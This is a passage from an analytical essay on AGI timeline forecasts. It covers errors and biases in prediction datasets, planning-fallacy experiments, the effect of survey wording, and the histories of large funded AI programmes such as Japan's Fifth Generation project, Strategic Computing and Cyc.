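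The predictions may also have clustered around calendar dates. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) charted the data, and one reader thought the chart showed several groups of predictors with different target dates. Most early predictors seemed to expect AI by about 2000, while many later ones favoured the 2020s and 2030s. On this reading, people would have given shorter times as their target date approached, rather than all repeating "20 years". The reader judged this by eye, and another reader warned that clusters found in so few points might not reappear in new data. Armstrong had run no formal statistics because he thought they would give a false sense of certainty.

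### The mislabelled experts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Of 62 expert predictions, 34% put AGI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of 33 non-expert ones. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this similarity to a misread spreadsheet.

The published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken "expert authority" to mean that the predictor was an expert. That column had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and Sotala agreed that this must have happened.

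Katja Grace concluded from the comments in the data that "expert authority" covered both predictions in which experts relied on unexplained intuition and predictions in which non-experts relied on experts. AI researchers who gave an argument therefore counted as non-experts, including the AGI researchers Goertzel and Marcus Hutter. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on one occasion but not on another.

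Only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong, although Grace had other doubts about 30 more. That was enough to invalidate the claim about experts, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. They had actually compared predictions based on expert intuition with predictions based on anything else. The two groups looked much alike, which didn't surprise Grace, because whether a person mentions their reasons on a given day is probably fairly random. This does suggest that people may not have arrived at their dates through the arguments they published with them.

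The other findings don't depend on the labels, so they still hold. Of the 95 predictions, 34 still fall in the 16-to-25-year band, and the predictors disagree just as widely. Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument is also unaffected. Studies of expertise suggest that experts do best at repetitive tasks that can be divided into parts and give quick feedback. Building AGI would happen once, and most people who predict it get no feedback.

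Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is progress through hard work and money, from insight. They think people are quite good at predicting grind, at least for projects they aren't directly involved in, and bad at predicting insight. A researcher who estimates "ten years, if funded" is assuming that AGI requires only grind. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such an estimate only if the researcher had made a good case that no new insight was needed, and they thought work on brain emulation was one of the few examples that did so convincingly.

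Their comparison with failed predictions is harder to assess. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those predictions had clustered at about the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong thought it very unlikely that well-informed modern experts would reproduce the pattern of their mistaken predecessors. But 15 is a small sample, and the failure of one prediction does not directly show whether a later one based on different evidence is wrong.

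### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts edited the collection and analysed it again. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed survey results, duplicates, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few missing predictions. This left 65, and their median date by Armstrong's method was still 2030.

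AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date for each prediction with up to two. The first was the latest year by which the predictor seemed to think AI was less likely than not to exist, and the second was the earliest year by which they seemed to think it was more likely than not to exist. A prediction that AI would not exist by 2080, for example, had only the first date. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second.

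The cluster looks weaker in the edited data. In the comparison that Armstrong added to Grace's correction, 36% of the edited predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, while the same share of the original predictions fell in a narrower band, 16 to 25 years ahead. Part of the change may come from the new way of reading statements, because AI Impacts would record "within thirty years" as thirty rather than fifteen.

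Predictors differed greatly by field. In the table below, the numbers of people and the median dates cover statements made since 2000 and use the "more likely than not" year. The last two columns seem to include earlier statements too.

| Group | People | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
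| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The collection has no AGI researchers from before 2000, so the 54% who predicted AGI within 10 to 25 years were seven people out of 13. The group's median prediction was therefore also in that range. This is the collection's closest test of the general claim. AGI researchers who published dates usually predicted AGI a little later than "5 to 15 years", although the two ranges overlap.

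In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AGI researchers' median predicted date for AGI was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic, so the groups differed mainly over whether AGI might be very far away. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions in earlier years, which could explain part of the gap.

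By early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2033, like that of the AGI researchers, after years in which most AI researchers had expected AGI much later. This agreement doesn't show that either forecast is right. The progress that moved the Metaculus forecast also came largely from scaled neural networks, while Goertzel, for one, had expected a different approach to succeed. An estimate for one favoured approach would be wrong if AGI arrived on the predicted date through another approach.

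### Predicting AGI within one's own lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted the year by which each person expected this to be possible against the year they would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case. Maes didn't keep the data.

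Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, collected predictions of the Singularity in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He found that about half the predictors expected it before they died, on the generous assumption that they would live to 100. Kelly proposed a law that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same tendency. A stronger version is that the predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life.

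Neither version fits the predictions of human-level AI. Kaj Sotala, whose figures appear with *AI timeline predictions*, assumed a life expectancy of 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, the figure was 19 of 46. In their paper, Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version on 55 predictions and found that only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

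AI Impacts also checked whether predictions varied with the predictor's age. If everyone expected AGI in the year they turned 80, a 40-year-old would say 40 years and a 70-year-old would say ten, and the correlation between age and predicted time to AGI would be −1. In the edited data, the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

People may still have a slight tendency to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. In a list of 37 predictions that Sotala posted, nine put AI in the last ten years of the predictor's expected life, compared with three in the decade before that and five in the decade after their expected death. But nine is a small number, and some of these matches will be coincidences. For example, a 60-year-old who thinks AI is 20 years away will expect it at age 80, even if the hope of being saved by it had no influence on the estimate.

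AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the hypothesis might still hold for mind uploading, because uploading could directly save someone from death and human-level AI apparently could not. AI Impacts treats the negative result as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly determine AI predictions. This seems right for the wish to live forever, but researchers of any age can wish for their own project to succeed, and a test based on lifespans would not detect the effect of that wish.

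### Who enters the field and who publishes

The surveys did not establish why AGI researchers give earlier dates than other AI researchers. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considers the same explanations for the gap in this collection: AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy), they may have greater expertise, or people who already expected AGI soon may be more likely to enter the field.

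The last explanation can hold even if every researcher is competent and sincere. People who think AGI is 60 years away have an obvious reason to work instead on something they might live to finish. Suppose a group of equally well-informed AI researchers have estimates spread evenly from 5 to 65 years, so their median is 35. If only those who expect AGI within 25 years choose to work on it, a third of the group will enter the field, and their median will be 15 years. The field's estimate will then be 20 years shorter than the whole group's, purely because of who joined.

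AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that selection bias makes AGI researchers' predictions at most about two decades earlier, which is roughly the whole gap between them and other AI researchers. Some of the gap could also come from pessimism among researchers who stayed out of AGI. AI Impacts expects this to matter less, because that group is much larger and losing a few optimists hardly changes its median.

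The data can't show how much of the gap comes from selection. Grace looked for clues in the shape of each group's predictions. The planning fallacy might shorten every estimate by the same fraction, and selection would leave mainly the early part of the wider field's range. Greater expertise might narrow the range, or rule out dates that less informed people still thought possible. All three would produce similar curves that roughly fit the data. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median for other AI researchers, which fits each explanation equally well. A better test would be to ask students for their predicted dates before they chose a field, then ask again several years later. If the future AGI researchers already gave earlier dates as students, selection would explain at least that part of the gap.

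80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests reducing selection effects by surveying AI researchers in general, as AI Impacts does. The average then gives less weight to optimism, but also less to expertise.

Collections of predictions are also biased by who chooses to publish a date. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, people are more likely to speak up if they expect AGI soon, because it seems more urgent, and publishers probably prefer alarming claims. People also tend to state opinions they think are unusual, which favours very early and very late dates. Some opinions never appear as predictions. For example, among people writing books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it in 2080 may have no reason to.

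Compilers can add to the bias in these collections by leaving out skeptics. An early version of the MIRI collection included a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It listed Kurzweil's bet that one would as a prediction, but not Kapor's bet that none would.

Collections of predictions may leave out cautious people because they give no date. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how researchers learn to "hedge and equivocate" when someone asks how long a very hard problem will take, and to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. In the early decades of AI, many sceptics also said that human-level AI was impossible, so Armstrong had no date to plot for them. His chart contains no predictions made before the 1990s that put human-level AI more than fifty years away,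 which makes early opinion look more optimistic than it was.

Surveys should suffer less from this filter, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes much less effort than writing a book. AI Impacts compared the median dates from surveys with those from public statements by similar people. The differences were as follows:

| People surveyed | Public statements | Survey | Difference in years |
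|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 participants | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| AGI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| Other AI researchers interviewed by Kruel | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| People outside AI, surveyed by Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

In three other surveys of more mixed groups, the median fell within the range of comparable statements. AI Impacts very roughly estimates the overall effect of publication at less than a decade. The true effect could be larger, because public statements sometimes mention a later year than the earliest one by which the speaker thinks AI is likely to arrive.

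AGI researchers' optimism seems to depend less on who publishes predictions than on who enters the field. The two comparisons show differences of seven years and minus two years, but the second is weak because Kruel's interviews also appear among the public statements. Surveying AGI researchers doesn't correct for the field's tendency to attract optimists, since everyone surveyed chose to work on AGI.

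### The missing condition

Armstrong and Sotala used the term "plans" for predictions of the form "if someone carries out this plan, it will succeed", and gave brain emulation as an example. Their 2012 analysis covered only timelines. An estimate such as "AGI in seven years with $25 million" is both a plan and a timeline, but under their rules for extracting a date, they recorded only the year.

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, set a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005, for a smarter-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave the date as 2010 "assuming we get started soon". He also said that $100 million a year would give him a reasonable chance of success by 2005. Kelly's chart nevertheless lists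 him under 2005, as though he had simply expected the Singularity that year. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

Nobody gave Yudkowsky $100 million a year, so his prediction for that level of funding remains untested, but anyone who checks only the date will record it as failed. A collection that ignores such conditions will count some researchers as wrong even though they never received the money. It may also make researchers look more confident than they were, if the compiler mistook a target for a forecast.

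Mixing the two kinds of statement can produce a typical answer that nobody gave. If half the statements in a collection were conditional estimates of 10 years and half were unconditional forecasts of 30, the average would be 20 years. There is no evidence that mixing caused the cluster at 15 to 25 years, but readers couldn't tell from a list of single dates if it had.

To separate conditional estimates from forecasts, a compiler would have to record the condition along with the date, then find out whether the money arrived and how much of it went to the approach in question. The same person's estimate without the money would also help. Goertzel's *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* gives nearly all of this. It estimates 2020 to 2035 without massive funding, which would be recorded as 2027 under Armstrong's rule for ranges. Its estimate with funding would get no date, because the FAQ is undated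 and the estimate counts years from when the money arrives.

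## Experiments on how people estimate long projects

Psychology students who expected to submit their theses in about 34 days took about 56. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada during their final semester and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. They then asked for the date if everything went as well as it could, and the date if everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

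| Prediction | Days predicted | Days taken | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students finished even by their worst-case date. The averages also understate how late the students were, because they exclude four who still had not submitted two semesters after the survey.

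The result is an example of the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. Their predictions can still be informative, since students who predicted a later date generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

In three further studies by Buehler and colleagues, students underestimated the time they would need for essays, household jobs and a computer tutorial, with average overruns of 18% to 84%. In one of these studies, students felt 74% certain on average that they would finish a school project by the date they gave, but they finished 37% of the projects by then. The researchers told some of these students that they would check the predictions against the results. This made no difference, so the students seem to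 have believed their dates. AGI researchers who are asking for money have a reason to exaggerate that the students lacked, but people can underestimate without such a reason.

### Realistic estimates and best cases

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to describe how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. A random third of them described a best case, another third a worst case and the rest a realistic case. Each student gave the date they would finish if events followed the description, and then the date they really expected to finish. The table gives the average dates relative to the deadline.

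| Description | Date if it came true | Date really expected | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before | 1.5 days before | 0.5 days after |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before | 0.3 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before | 0.1 days before |

The dates from the realistic and best-case descriptions did not differ significantly, but with fewer than 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a day. The essay *Planning Fallacy* therefore goes too far in calling such answers "indistinguishable". Independent raters also found the best cases more optimistic, scoring them 8.5 out of 10, against 7.4 for the realistic cases and 2.7 for the worst.

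The thesis study is a better guide to the size of the difference, because every student answered both questions. Their best estimates were 6.5 days later than their best cases, but they finished 28.1 days later than their best cases. Their best estimates therefore allowed for about 23% of the actual delay. People's realistic estimates seem to be best cases with a small margin added.

Buehler and colleagues found a likely reason by asking students to think aloud while they estimated. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project and how it would go, 3% were about possible problems, and 1% were about problems on earlier projects.

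Making people think about possible problems did not reduce their underestimation in experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues, which suggests that overlooking problems isn't the main cause. Students who had just described a worst case predicted about the same final date as other students. When students wrote both a best and a worst case, their final dates followed the best case, regardless of which they wrote first. In another experiment, 98 students wrote stories about completing their tax returns. A plausible story in which everything went badly had no more effect on their predictions than an implausible one.

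The same stories did affect other people's predictions. Observers who read an optimistic story expected its writer to finish the tax return 21.6 days before the deadline, while those who read a pessimistic story expected 6.4 days. Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people want their own projects to go well and so disregard reasons why they might not. Asking a researcher to describe what could go wrong may therefore give a funder useful information without changing the researcher's own predicted date.

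### Why "if fully funded" may invite a best case

AGI researchers outside the large companies most readily mention lack of money as an obstacle. The phrase "if fully funded" removes that obstacle without reference to any others. A researcher who hears it may picture the plan with its main difficulty gone, much as the students pictured theirs, and estimate how long the planned steps would take. That estimate would leave out delays that aren't steps in the plan, such as waiting for a missing idea or losing a year when the only person who understands the code leaves.

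This is an inference. No known experiment has tested it on AGI researchers.

Buehler and colleagues asked students why they and their friends had missed deadlines. Judges rated the causes students gave for their own failures as more temporary and more specific to the one project than the causes they gave for their friends' failures. A cause of this kind, such as a visit from relatives, gives the person no reason to change the next estimate. Goertzel's defence that his five years never began likewise gives him no reason to change his.

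The explanation may be true. Buehler and colleagues point out that people who finish late may really have had more bad luck. Goertzel's projects were short of staff.

The AGI-09 survey is evidence against the simplest form of the inference. Participants who imagined massive funding for AGI research moved their dates earlier by only a few years, and readily described how the money might do harm. So being asked to assume funding doesn't automatically make people forget about problems. But those participants were mostly imagining what other people would do with the money, which put them in the position of the observers in the tax experiment. The best-case effect should be stronger when people imagine the money going to their own project.

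An inexpensive experiment could test whether AGI researchers already take "if fully funded" to mean "if all goes well." It would randomly assign them to estimate how long their approach would take either with full funding or with full funding and no unexpected difficulties. Nearly the same answer from both groups would show that they do.

### Starting from similar projects

The usual remedy is to begin with how long similar projects took, which psychologists call the outside view. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the full method, reference class forecasting, which Kahneman developed with Dan Lovallo. The forecaster collects similar projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. Bent Flyvbjerg simplified the method by comparing the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects.

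A similar correction for time would multiply the predicted duration by the ratio of actual to predicted durations in past projects. In the thesis study that ratio was 55.5/33.9, or about 1.64, so a later student who expected to need 40 days should plan for about 66.

Buehler and colleagues tested a simple form of the remedy on 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted when they would finish, with no special instructions. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out what date this implied for the tutorial and described how they might come to finish then.

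| Group | Days predicted | Days taken | Average error in days | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Connected them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering the past made almost no difference by itself. Connecting it to the present task removed the bias toward early dates, but the average size of the error stayed the same, because about as many students now predicted too late as too early. The remedy therefore helps a donor considering a single project much less than someone budgeting for many, for whom the errors roughly cancel out.

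Buehler and colleagues were not sure why the remedy worked, since the third group had both used their past experience and imagined a slower course of events. The later experiments suggest that the past experience mattered, because imagining a slower course had no effect on its own.

In another study, 123 observers predicted when students from the first group would finish the tutorial. They considered past experience without being prompted, but were too pessimistic, expecting the tutorial to take 8.5 days on average when it took 6.8. Their predictions were no more accurate than the students' own. Outsiders may also be too pessimistic about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI succeeding at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years after the experts' and nine years after the superforecasters'.

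A more basic problem with AGI is that nobody has completed an AGI project. The forecaster must use a wider class, such as ambitious research programmes in general, and the answer depends on which programmes belong in it. The class must also include failures. Suppose it contains ten well-funded programmes, of which four succeeded after an average of 12 years and six never did. This implies that a new programme has a 40% chance of success, and the 12-year average applies only to programmes that succeed. The class has no median time to completion because fewer than half of its programmes were completed.

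Researchers can also estimate a project's remaining time from its pace so far. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the survey's direct question about HLMI. This method assumes a constant pace, though most respondents thought progress had sped up.

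Goertzel's figures allow the same calculation. In 2010 he estimated that CogPrime was about 40% implemented, and he had been refining its design since about 1996. At that pace the remaining 60% would take another 21 years. His estimate of five years to a toddler-level AI does not conflict with this, because it assumed many more staff, but the difference shows how much he was relying on what they would achieve. The calculation also depends on the 40% figure, and people may be no better at judging how much work remains than how long it will take.

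### How the wording of a question changes the date

AI researchers' dates also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group estimated the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other estimated the chance that it would exist after a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. The survey's published figure of 24 years comes from combining the two.

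The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of question gives more accurate answers. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different opinions. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and came up with one when asked.

A researcher who tells a journalist "ten years" is roughly answering the first form of the question, with the probability left out. If the difference between the two forms also applies to estimates of one's own project, the same researcher might give chances of success that imply even odds in about 20 years. Nobody seems to have tested this with conditional estimates. An interviewer could easily ask for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years of full funding, and the answers would also show how likely the researcher thinks it is that the approach will never work.

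The other randomised difference, whether respondents were asked about all tasks or all occupations, had an even larger effect. The two dates for even odds were 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Portfolio puts the gap at 56 years in the round published in September 2026. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it is still more than three times as long as those respondents expected to wait for HLMI.

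The wording has much less effect on the 10% date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives 10% dates 9 years ahead for all tasks and 20 years ahead for all occupations. In 2023 the figures were 4 years for tasks and 14 years for occupations, close to the two ends of the 5-to-15-year range, so a 10% date can fall near either end depending on which question was asked.

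In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought that occupations involved more physical work, or that automating an occupation meant that employers would actually replace the workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. This last misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

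The order of the questions may also have led respondents to give later dates for the automation of all occupations, because it made them think about hard cases first. They considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. If so, AI researchers forecasting the whole field behaved like the observers in the tax experiment, who took problems into account. The same hard cases might have less effect on a researcher's estimate for a favoured approach, since people tend to disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own projects.

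### Grant lengths and round numbers

Two simpler explanations of the 5-to-15-year range don't depend on the work AGI requires. One is that the range matches how far ahead researchers plan and how long funders pay. Five years is a plausible length for a large grant, and most researchers can expect to work for at least another 15 years.

No known study connects AGI estimates with the length of grants. The closest experimental evidence is on deadlines. In the tutorial study, students with a one-week deadline expected to finish a one-hour job in 3.9 days, while those with a two-week deadline expected to finish the same job in 7.9 days. When students listed their thoughts while predicting, only 4% mentioned the deadline. The time available can evidently influence an estimate without the person mentioning it, so a researcher might estimate five years because funders think in five-year periods,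 but sincerely attribute the number to the design.

However, the students were predicting when they would do a short task, while an AGI researcher is predicting how long a very large one will take. The students also had to meet the deadline to receive course credit, whereas researchers don't have to deliver AGI by the end of a grant. Goertzel's 2010 budget started from a fixed five years and is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

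Older people's predictions were no shorter than younger people's in AI Impacts' collection, which is evidence against career length as an explanation. Most of those predictions were not conditional on funding, so the test is indirect. The range of estimates is also wide enough to match one grant, three grants in a row or the second half of a career, so it is hard to show that any of them is the cause.

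There is better evidence that people favour round numbers. Of the 12 known estimates that depend on money or a concentrated effort, nine were given as numbers of years rather than calendar dates. Eight of those nine include a five or a ten, such as "3 to 10" or "5 to 7", and the exception is the OpenCog supporter's two years. If people chose whole numbers with no preference, only about one in five would be a multiple of five. Most of the nine come from Goertzel, so they may mostly reflect his habits, but Marek Rosa also said he chose ten years because it was vague.

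A preference for round numbers can explain why a researcher says ten years rather than eleven, but not why they say ten rather than thirty, which is just as round. Rounding to the nearest five moves an estimate by at most two and a half years, so the estimate must already be close to ten for some other reason. The surveys have a similar limitation, because their designers chose to ask about 10, 20 and 50 years. The students in the planning experiments gave a calendar date, often with a time of day, and still underestimated how long they would take, so the planning fallacy can occur without round numbers.

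### From weeks to decades

The experiments are good evidence that capable people can sincerely underestimate how long their work will take. The students knew their tasks, had no investors to impress and in some cases knew that the researchers would check. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have since found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. A short estimate from an AGI researcher therefore doesn't prove salesmanship or incompetence.

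The size of the students' errors is much less useful. Multiplying 5 to 15 years by the thesis study's ratio of 1.64 gives about 8 to 25 years. The smallest overrun in the same series of studies would give 6 to 18 years, and the largest 9 to 28. There is no good reason to choose one of these ranges, especially since Thomas, in a thesis on how people estimate time, found that a task's length affects both the accuracy and the bias of their estimates.

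The tasks in these experiments are also known to be achievable. Students write theses every year, and those in the study had about eight weeks left on average. The experiments concern how long a workable plan takes, so they don't show whether an approach can work at all, which is the greater uncertainty for most AGI designs.

Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to groups, or to tasks without deadlines. AGI projects usually involve a group and have no deadline. There is a little evidence on both points. Students in the thesis course, which had no external deadline, overran by more than students with the tutorial. Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which engineers at power stations consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul equipment.

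For projects lasting years, Buehler and colleagues offer only examples. In 1871 British Columbia joined Canada on condition that a railway reach the Pacific coast within ten years, and it took 14. Planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to take about six years, and it took 16. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised a stadium with a retractable roof in seven years, but the roof took 20. These forecasts covered about as many years as the AGI estimates. But the projects are famous because they finished so late, and their builders already knew how railways and roofs work.

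AGI researchers also have less opportunity than students to learn from their mistakes. Thomas found that people estimated a task more accurately when they had already done all or a large part of it. A student finds out within weeks whether a prediction was right and makes dozens more before graduating, while someone who says that AGI will take ten years has to wait that long to find out.

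## Research programmes that received large funding

Since the 1980s, four large programmes have had nearly the conditions AGI researchers ask for: a named goal, about ten years and a great deal of money. They were Japan's Fifth Generation project, the Strategic Computing programme in the United States, the knowledge base Cyc and Europe's Human Brain Project. None produced human-level AI, but most had promised something narrower, so it would be unfair to count those as failed attempts at AGI.

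### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a computer that would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge and use many processors at once. Most computers of the time did arithmetic one step after another. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, from ICOT, the institute that did the research, gives the aim as "knowledge information processing" and does not mention human-level intelligence.

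Outsiders expected more of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes the goal as an operating system that would work out what a user wanted and then do it. It also reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* article with the subheading "Machines That Would Think".

The ministry funded the Fifth Generation Computer Project in three stages, with a budget that depended on what the researchers had achieved. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The project employed about 100 young engineers. That is nearly 17 times the budget and three times the staff that Goertzel proposed in 2010.

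By 1992 the institute had a working machine with about 1,000 processors. According to ICOT, it ran some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor and was the most powerful machine for processing symbols. The researchers had also built experimental systems for legal reasoning and for writing programs.

The *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The design had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry had since moved in another direction. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said that critics had called the project reckless at the start and now complained that it had failed to achieve "such grand goals".

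In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success, mainly because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Bibel was a sympathetic judge because he had known the project's leaders since 1979 and shared Fuchi's vision.

Both verdicts can be right, because the engineers built much of what they had described but few people had a use for it. The funding lasted the full ten years, so a lack of money does not explain the disappointment. A finished AGI design could also disappoint its funder if few people had a use for it.

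### Strategic Computing

Fear of the Japanese project helped the Pentagon agency DARPA win money for its own programme. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the cost at $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and Roland and Shiman never had full access to its records.

The programme's stated goal was machine intelligence, with machines that would carry out ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a human. Levin and Maas therefore count it as an attempt at what people now call AGI, by an agency that wrongly believed it was already on the runway. This describes the ambition fairly, but the products DARPA promised were narrower: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders plan battles.

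The programme's founders disagreed about making such promises. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what they made possible. He thought research was too unpredictable to specify the products in advance. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on products because Congress and the armed services would not pay for anything vaguer. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper also knew that the outcome was uncertain, but saw that promising products would bring a larger budget. The plan was therefore written partly to win funding, and readers could not take its targets as the researchers' best estimates.

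The results varied widely:

| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language | Met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan |
| Naval battle planning | Gave the navy two useful expert systems |
| Pilot's assistant | Produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Self-driving vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, though research vehicles continued |
| General-purpose expert systems | Never worked as a single system |
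| Computers with many processors | Worked, but were very hard to program |

Expert systems are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. DARPA had hoped for one adaptable expert system that could coordinate many kinds of reasoning, but got separate programs that each worked for a particular task. Computer vision was the other great disappointment, and the vehicle could not succeed without it. But by the autumn of 1989, one speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, in close to real time.

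Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected. DARPA tried at least eight management schemes, its first leaders left in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. One could therefore argue that the programme never had a fair chance. However, speech recognition succeeded under the same poor management while vision did not, which suggests that much of the difference came from the technical problems themselves, though the cuts may not have affected both equally.

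In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), the reviewer John Alic thought it would be misleading to call the programme a failure. Military systems can take 15 to 20 years to reach the field, and the programme's goals had changed several times. Roland and Shiman mention a logistics program which, by one account, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

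DARPA had quietly stopped pursuing machine intelligence by about 1990. It redirected the work towards very fast computers for scientific calculation, and Congress never demanded an explanation of what had happened to the original goal. An estimate of "ten years if funded" may therefore never get a clear test even if the money comes, because the funder can change the goal before the ten years are up.

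### Cyc

American computer companies responded to the Fifth Generation project by forming a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Douglas Lenat began Cyc there in 1984. He expected his staff to need about a decade to write down enough everyday knowledge, such as the fact that nobody can be in two cities at once, for the system to understand ordinary text. After that, he expected it to learn mostly by reading.

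Lenat promised a foundation for general intelligence in about ten years, but did not claim that AGI itself would exist by then. The consortium paid for the first decade. In the mid-1990s he moved the project to his own company, Cycorp, which was funded by contracts with government agencies and businesses. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of statements, and its staff had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it. It could reason well about subjects they had prepared in detail, but people still had to supply much of its knowledge.

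Cyc had at least six times the 165 person-years in Goertzel's 2010 plan, all for a single design. Supporters of hand-coded knowledge can say that Cyc never had the budget of a crash programme and that clients' problems took up much of the staff's time. Goertzel said much the same of his own projects.

Lenat's plan can also be tested in a way that depends little on the size of its budget. If knowing more makes reading easier, each year of hand-coding should have reduced the work needed for the next year's additions, until the system needed little help. A small budget would only have delayed that point. After almost four decades, it seems more likely that the point was much further away than Lenat thought, or that hand-coding could not reach it. Lenat still saw a role for the approach, and argued in 2023 that language models needed something like Cyc to make their reasoning trustworthy.

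### The Human Brain Project

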